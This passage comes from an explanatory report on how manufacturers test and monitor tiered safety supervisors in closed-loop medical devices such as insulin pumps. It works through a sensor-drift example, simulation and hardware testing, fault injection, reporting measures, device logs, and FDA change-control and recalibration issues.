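The delays in Strom's trial lasted up to three days, partly because the software did not check whether the patient still needed the blocked drug. A closed-loop device could correct such a mistake sooner if its sensor measures the effect of withholding treatment. An insulin system could do so within hours, but an epilepsy stimulator's effects are slower, so it would need a scheduled review.

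The uneven distribution of alarms among patients matters more for a personal device than for a hospital ward. When one patient on a ward sets off thousands of false alarms, the burden falls mainly on the staff, who can change the settings. If a pump or implant restricted treatment at every false alarm, that patient would bear all the harm. Manufacturers could have the software flag any patient whose treatment is repeatedly restricted, so that a clinician can find out whether the cause is the device, its settings or an unusual but harmless feature of the patient's body.

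## Testing and monitoring a tiered design

A manufacturer who adds tiers to a device has to show that the tiers prevent more harm than they cause. No single test can show this, because each leaves out part of the device, the patient or the user. Following one fault through all the tests shows what each misses.

Suppose a woman with an insulin pump is asleep at 1 a.m., with her glucose on target at 110 milligrams per decilitre. Her sensor begins to drift. Every five minutes the reading drops another 2.5 below the true value, so by 3 a.m. it shows 50. At 3:05 the sensor reads correctly again. For simplicity, her true glucose stays at 110 until then, because insulin she received earlier is still working.

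Her pump uses the forecasting rule described earlier, which stops background insulin when the sensor reading is on course to fall below 80 within half an hour. The pump stops the insulin at 1:35 and restarts it at 3:05. At 0.8 units an hour, she misses 1.2 units. If one unit lowers her glucose by 50, her glucose ends up about 60 too high, at 170. A good supervisory layer would detect the drift early, switch the pump to a fixed rate, and return to automatic control soon after the sensor recovered.

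### Simulated patients

In what the FDA calls entirely virtual testing, computer models replace the patient, the sensor and the pump. Engineers can simulate the same night twice, with and without the supervisor, and the difference between the two runs is the supervisor's effect. A clinical study can't make this comparison because a patient can't repeat the same night.

Simulation can also cover far more cases than any other test. The FDA suggests checking that a device meets its specifications across all combinations of its adjustable settings. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and varying the size of the drift multiplies that number.

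Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend testing an algorithm in several simulated populations that differ in how well the treatment works, how much people vary and how much data goes missing. Their own algorithms decide when to send messages that encourage people to exercise or brush their teeth, so a mistake does little harm. The same method could reveal when a drift detector works only for the average patient.

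A simulated sensor drifts only in the ways its programmers thought of. A steady drift of 2.5 per reading is easy to program, but a real sensor may drop, partly recover and drop again. The simulated patient can also be too simple. If engineers test a controller on the same patient model they used to design it, the controller will seem better than it is. The FDA expects the two models to differ, and recommends comparing a model's predictions with data not used to build it. KnowSafe's forecasts, for example, were much less accurate on recordings from real patients than in its simulators.

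### Real hardware with a simulated patient

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real device treats a simulated patient. A signal generator feeds the simulated glucose level to the device, and an instrument measures how much insulin the pump delivers and sends the result to the patient model. Engineers can find faults that exist only in the finished product, such as a lost radio message, a rounded dose or a timer that restarts when the battery runs low. In the test case, they could check whether the pump resumes delivery at 3:05 if its link to the sensor drops out at 3:04.

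A test on the real device runs in real time, so one with two hours of drift and three hours of recovery takes five hours. A single test rig running day and night could complete about 1,750 of these a year. Engineers would therefore use simulation to find the most worrying cases and then repeat those on the hardware.

The test equipment adds its own errors and delays, which the FDA asks manufacturers to measure and allow for. A 20-second delay hardly matters for glucose, but in the opioid interlock example it would use up more than half of the 35 seconds to spare.

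A test that replaces the sensor's filament with an electrical signal also can't show how the filament behaves under the skin when someone lies on it. That requires testing in animals or people. The FDA says animal studies should address what analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot, and asks manufacturers to explain how the animal differs from a human patient.

### Injecting faults, and events that look like faults

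Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, in a simulation or on real hardware, and recording the response. The FDA gives sensor noise, lost readings and actuator failure as examples of disturbances to test, and wants manufacturers to consider how faults might interact. For the drifting sensor, engineers would vary the speed and length of the drift, then add a meal or a lost phone connection.

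The cumulative-sum detector described earlier shows why such a test has to continue after the fault ends. Suppose the detector predicts each reading from the previous one and the insulin delivered, with an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 20, as before. Each drifting reading is 2.5 below the prediction, so it adds only 0.5 to the total, which reaches 12 by 3 a.m. The first correct reading is then 60 above the prediction and adds 58, so the alarm sounds only once the sensor has recovered. If the device responds by blocking automatic corrections, it does so just when the patient needs more insulin. A test that ended at 3 a.m. would have recorded the missed fault but not the harmful restriction.

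With an allowance of 1, each drifting reading adds 1.5 and the alarm sounds after 70 minutes. But ordinary noise also accumulates faster, so false alarms become more common. Engineers can only measure the false alarm rate on nights without faults, so a test set made up entirely of faults is misleading.

The test set also needs real events that look like the fault. Suppose the woman exercised in the evening, and her glucose really does fall from 110 to 50 between 1 and 3 a.m. The readings are the same as in the drift case, but now stopping insulin is correct, and switching to a fixed rate could be dangerous. Software that has only these readings and the dose record can't tell the two cases apart, however it is tuned or trained, so the design needs another measurement, such as a finger-prick test.

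Fault injection can show how a device responds to sensor drift, but not how often sensors drift in daily use. It also does not cover faults that nobody thought to inject.

### Testing whether people can take over

Suppose the supervisor prompts the user for a finger-prick at 2 a.m., when the sensor reads 80. In a usability test, volunteers could respond to this prompt using a real pump connected to a simulated patient. The test would show whether they understand the message, find the right menu and trust the finger-prick over the sensor, and whether any of them eat sugar before doing the finger-prick.

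If 15 volunteers all succeed, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The volunteers are also awake and expecting something to happen. The FDA recommends giving participants the same training real users will get, and designing scenarios and follow-up questions that can reveal complacency. It adds that testing during actual use may be necessary. For the sleeping woman, that means a study at home, since a laboratory test in the afternoon cannot show whether the alarm would wake her.

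The supervisor can also run silently on real patients, logging the interventions it would have made without making them. One hundred people wearing it for three months would provide 25 patient-years of data. At seven false activations per patient-year, the study would record about 175. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%, provided that a few patients don't account for most of them. But a complication that affects one patient in 100 each year would probably not occur at all during the study. A silent run also can't measure the effect of restrictions, because nobody's treatment changes.

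The FDA has mentioned this method for another kind of device. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists "shadow deployment" among the forms of evidence under consideration. In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks how to weigh escalating too many cases against escalating too few in software that decides how urgently patients need care. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any approach.

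### Six measures to report together

The rate of false activations is the number of false activations divided by the time patients wore the device. Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a hazard, for instance a sensor reading that differs by more than 20% from a finger-prick test. They also have to decide whether three alarms in one night count as one activation or three.

Researchers should measure response time from the start of the hazard and report it alongside missed events. Otherwise, a detector that misses all slow drifts will look faster than one that detects them late.

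If a person has to act, the response time includes their delay. Liu (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, cites a hospital study of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Staff who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, so the alert may not account for the whole difference.

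Time spent restricted is the number of hours the device spends in each tier. Treatment lost while restricted is the difference between what the device delivered and what the patient needed, which a simulation can calculate but a clinical study can only estimate. A return to normal is successful if automatic control resumes and no new restriction or harm follows within a set period, such as 24 hours.

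The invented figures below are for one patient-year with five drifts like the one in the test case. Both designs respond by switching to a fixed rate that is 0.2 units an hour less than the patient needs. Design A waits for strong evidence and stays at the fixed rate until the user responds, which takes five hours on average. Design B acts on weaker evidence and switches back by itself after 1.5 hours on average.

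| Measure | No supervisor | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False activations | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| Missed drifts, out of 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to response | – | 65 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time restricted | 0 | 50 hours | 36 hours |
| Insulin lost while restricted | 0 | 10 units | 7.2 units |
| Insulin lost to drift | 6 units | 3.6 units | 1.2 units |
| Successful returns | – | 9 of 10 | 18 of 24 |

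Design B has nearly three times as many false activations as design A and six failed returns instead of one, but it is better on every other measure. A manufacturer that reported only false activations would choose design A.

The first column matters most. Each restriction under design A withholds one unit of insulin from the patient and raises her glucose by about 50, nearly as much as an undetected drift. With ten restrictions a year, she would be better off without the supervisor, unless it also protected her from something worse, such as a falsely high reading. Under design B, a restriction raises her glucose by only about 15. She misses more insulin over the year than she would without a supervisor, but in amounts too small to matter much, and she has one bad night instead of five. Whether that is worth 20 needless activations depends on how many of them wake her and whether she eventually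 switches the feature off.

### What the device should log

The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log their variables and settings, every mode change, the number of clinician interventions and anything the user enters. The log should contain whatever investigators need to find the root cause of a failure. For the drift, that would include each reading, when and why the pump changed mode, and when automatic control resumed. Recording the software version and the thresholds in force would also help, since both may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

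Such a log records exactly how long the device was restricted and how long the patient wore it, which is needed to calculate any rate. Manufacturers can't tell from the log whether an activation was false unless somebody took a finger-prick reading. Missed events are even harder to identify, because when the supervisor fails to detect drift, there is no mode switch to investigate. To find these events, manufacturers would have to compare sensor readings with finger-prick readings on a sample of nights when nothing seemed to happen.

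Ghosh and colleagues suggest feeding logged states back into the software to check that it makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or the software has changed. They warn that small devices may lack the storage for a full record. An insulin system makes 288 decisions a day and could easily store them all, but an implant that samples a brain signal hundreds of times a second may have room only for excerpts. Investigators could then be unable to reconstruct what the implant did.

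### Why adverse-event reports cannot give rates

Manufacturers, clinicians and patients report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which notes that manufacturers can use device logs in these reports. As with the Libre sensors and the Mobi pump, nobody can calculate an injury rate from the reports without knowing how many of the injuries the device caused, how many went unreported and how long patients had used the device.

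Comparing the safety of two pumps from injury reports requires knowing how many people use each pump and what share of injuries they report. Suppose pump X has 90 reported injuries among 100,000 users and pump Y has 30 among 10,000. X has more reports, but Y has a higher reported rate, at 30 per 10,000 users compared with 9 for X. If people report one in ten of the injuries from X but half of those from Y, the true rates are 90 per 10,000 for X and 60 for Y, so X is worse. Publicity changes the share that people report, so reports can rise after a recall even if injuries do not.

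Adverse-event reports are particularly poor at capturing mild, repeated over-intervention. The woman in the test case would probably never file one, because her sensor is working and her waking glucose of 170 could have many causes. Reports are better at revealing unexpected faults, as when users told Abbott about falsely low readings. Boston Scientific could calculate rates for its ACCOLADE pacemakers because it knew how many it had distributed.

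### How trials of AI devices record errors and harms

Unlike adverse-event reports, randomised trials record how many patients a device was used on, but trials of AI devices often leave out the harms. In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) found in preliminary searches that reporting of harms varied and that many papers did not mention adverse events at all. They also cite earlier reviews that found poor adherence to CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting AI trials that asks researchers to analyse the system's errors.

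These first impressions come from the plan for a systematic review, for which Kale and colleagues had screened 11,913 papers and selected 423 to examine in full. The plan does not include the share of trials that omit harms. When a trial reports no adverse events, there may have been none, or the investigators may not have looked for them.

Their definitions separate an AI error, which is an inaccurate output, from the harm that may follow. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. If a learned supervisor classifies the drifting sensor as sound, that is an error, and the woman's high glucose is the harm. If the supervisor makes the same mistake whenever a patient sleeps on the sensor, it has a failure mode. The review will also compare how often the AI is wrong with how often clinicians act on the mistake. In a device that acts by itself, no clinician decides whether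 to act on the output, so a trial would need to report errors even when they did no harm.

### Changing the software after approval

A manufacturer may want to retrain its drift detector once it has data from thousands of users. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that, with a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer would not need a separate authorisation for each significant change. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan includes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

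For the drift detector, the plan might allow retraining twice a year on recordings from the same model of sensor. Each new version would have to pass the same fault tests as the old one, with limits on missed drifts and false activations. The FDA first issued final guidance on such plans in December 2024, and regulators in other countries may follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has completed a document on how agencies can adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

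Liu objects that a plan may not cover problems that emerge only in use. If patients turn out to sleep through the request for a finger-prick, retraining the detector will not help, and the manufacturer may need a new submission. Liu proposes deciding before a device goes into use what will trigger a review: a single serious case, a monitored figure that crosses a set limit, or a software update that could affect performance. For the insulin pump, the triggers could be a hospital admission after a falsely low reading, a doubling of false activations, and any retraining.

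The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in October 2026. According to the Federal Register, the final version will recommend what manufacturers should submit to show that such a device is safe and effective. The draft also proposes recommendations for designing and developing these devices over their whole life. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version has moved from the agency's B-list to its top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. These priorities are goals and don't guarantee publication.

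### Why retraining shifts every threshold

In the earlier decision example, the severe tier was the best choice above a fault probability of about 62%. That threshold depends only on the benefits and harms of the tiers, so retraining the detector does not change it. But the supervisor compares the threshold with the detector's score, and retraining can change the fault probability that a given score corresponds to.

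In that example, faults were present in 1 in 1,000 checks, and one alarm raised the probability of a fault to about 9%, which justified a dose cap but not ending automatic control. Because faults are so rare, engineers often add more of them to the training data. If faults then make up 1 in 50 examples, the odds of a fault before an alarm are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies the odds by 99, the ratio of the 99% detection rate to the 1% false-alarm rate, which gives odds of 99 to 49, or a probability of 67%. Unless the engineers correct for the change, the device will end automatic control after a single alarm, which used to trigger only a dose cap.

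The area under the curve, a common accuracy test, would miss this because it measures how well a model ranks faulty cases above sound ones, and the ranking has not changed. Engineers therefore also need to check calibration, meaning whether about 67% of cases scored 67% are faults when faults occur as often as they do in daily use. They also need to check the persistence rules, since the retrained detector's false alarms may last longer than before.

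Hospitals have had a similar problem with software that only raises alerts. Liu describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. The reported area under the curve was 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but an outside test at one academic centre found 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its replacement ranked patients better but performed differently across hospitals, so each hospital had to retest it and set new alert thresholds.

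An insulin pump's user cannot work out new thresholds herself, so the manufacturer has to do it for every version of the detector. A new sensor from an outside supplier can shift the detector's scores just as retraining can. The FDA advises manufacturers to have a process for identifying such changes and checking whether the device still meets its specifications.
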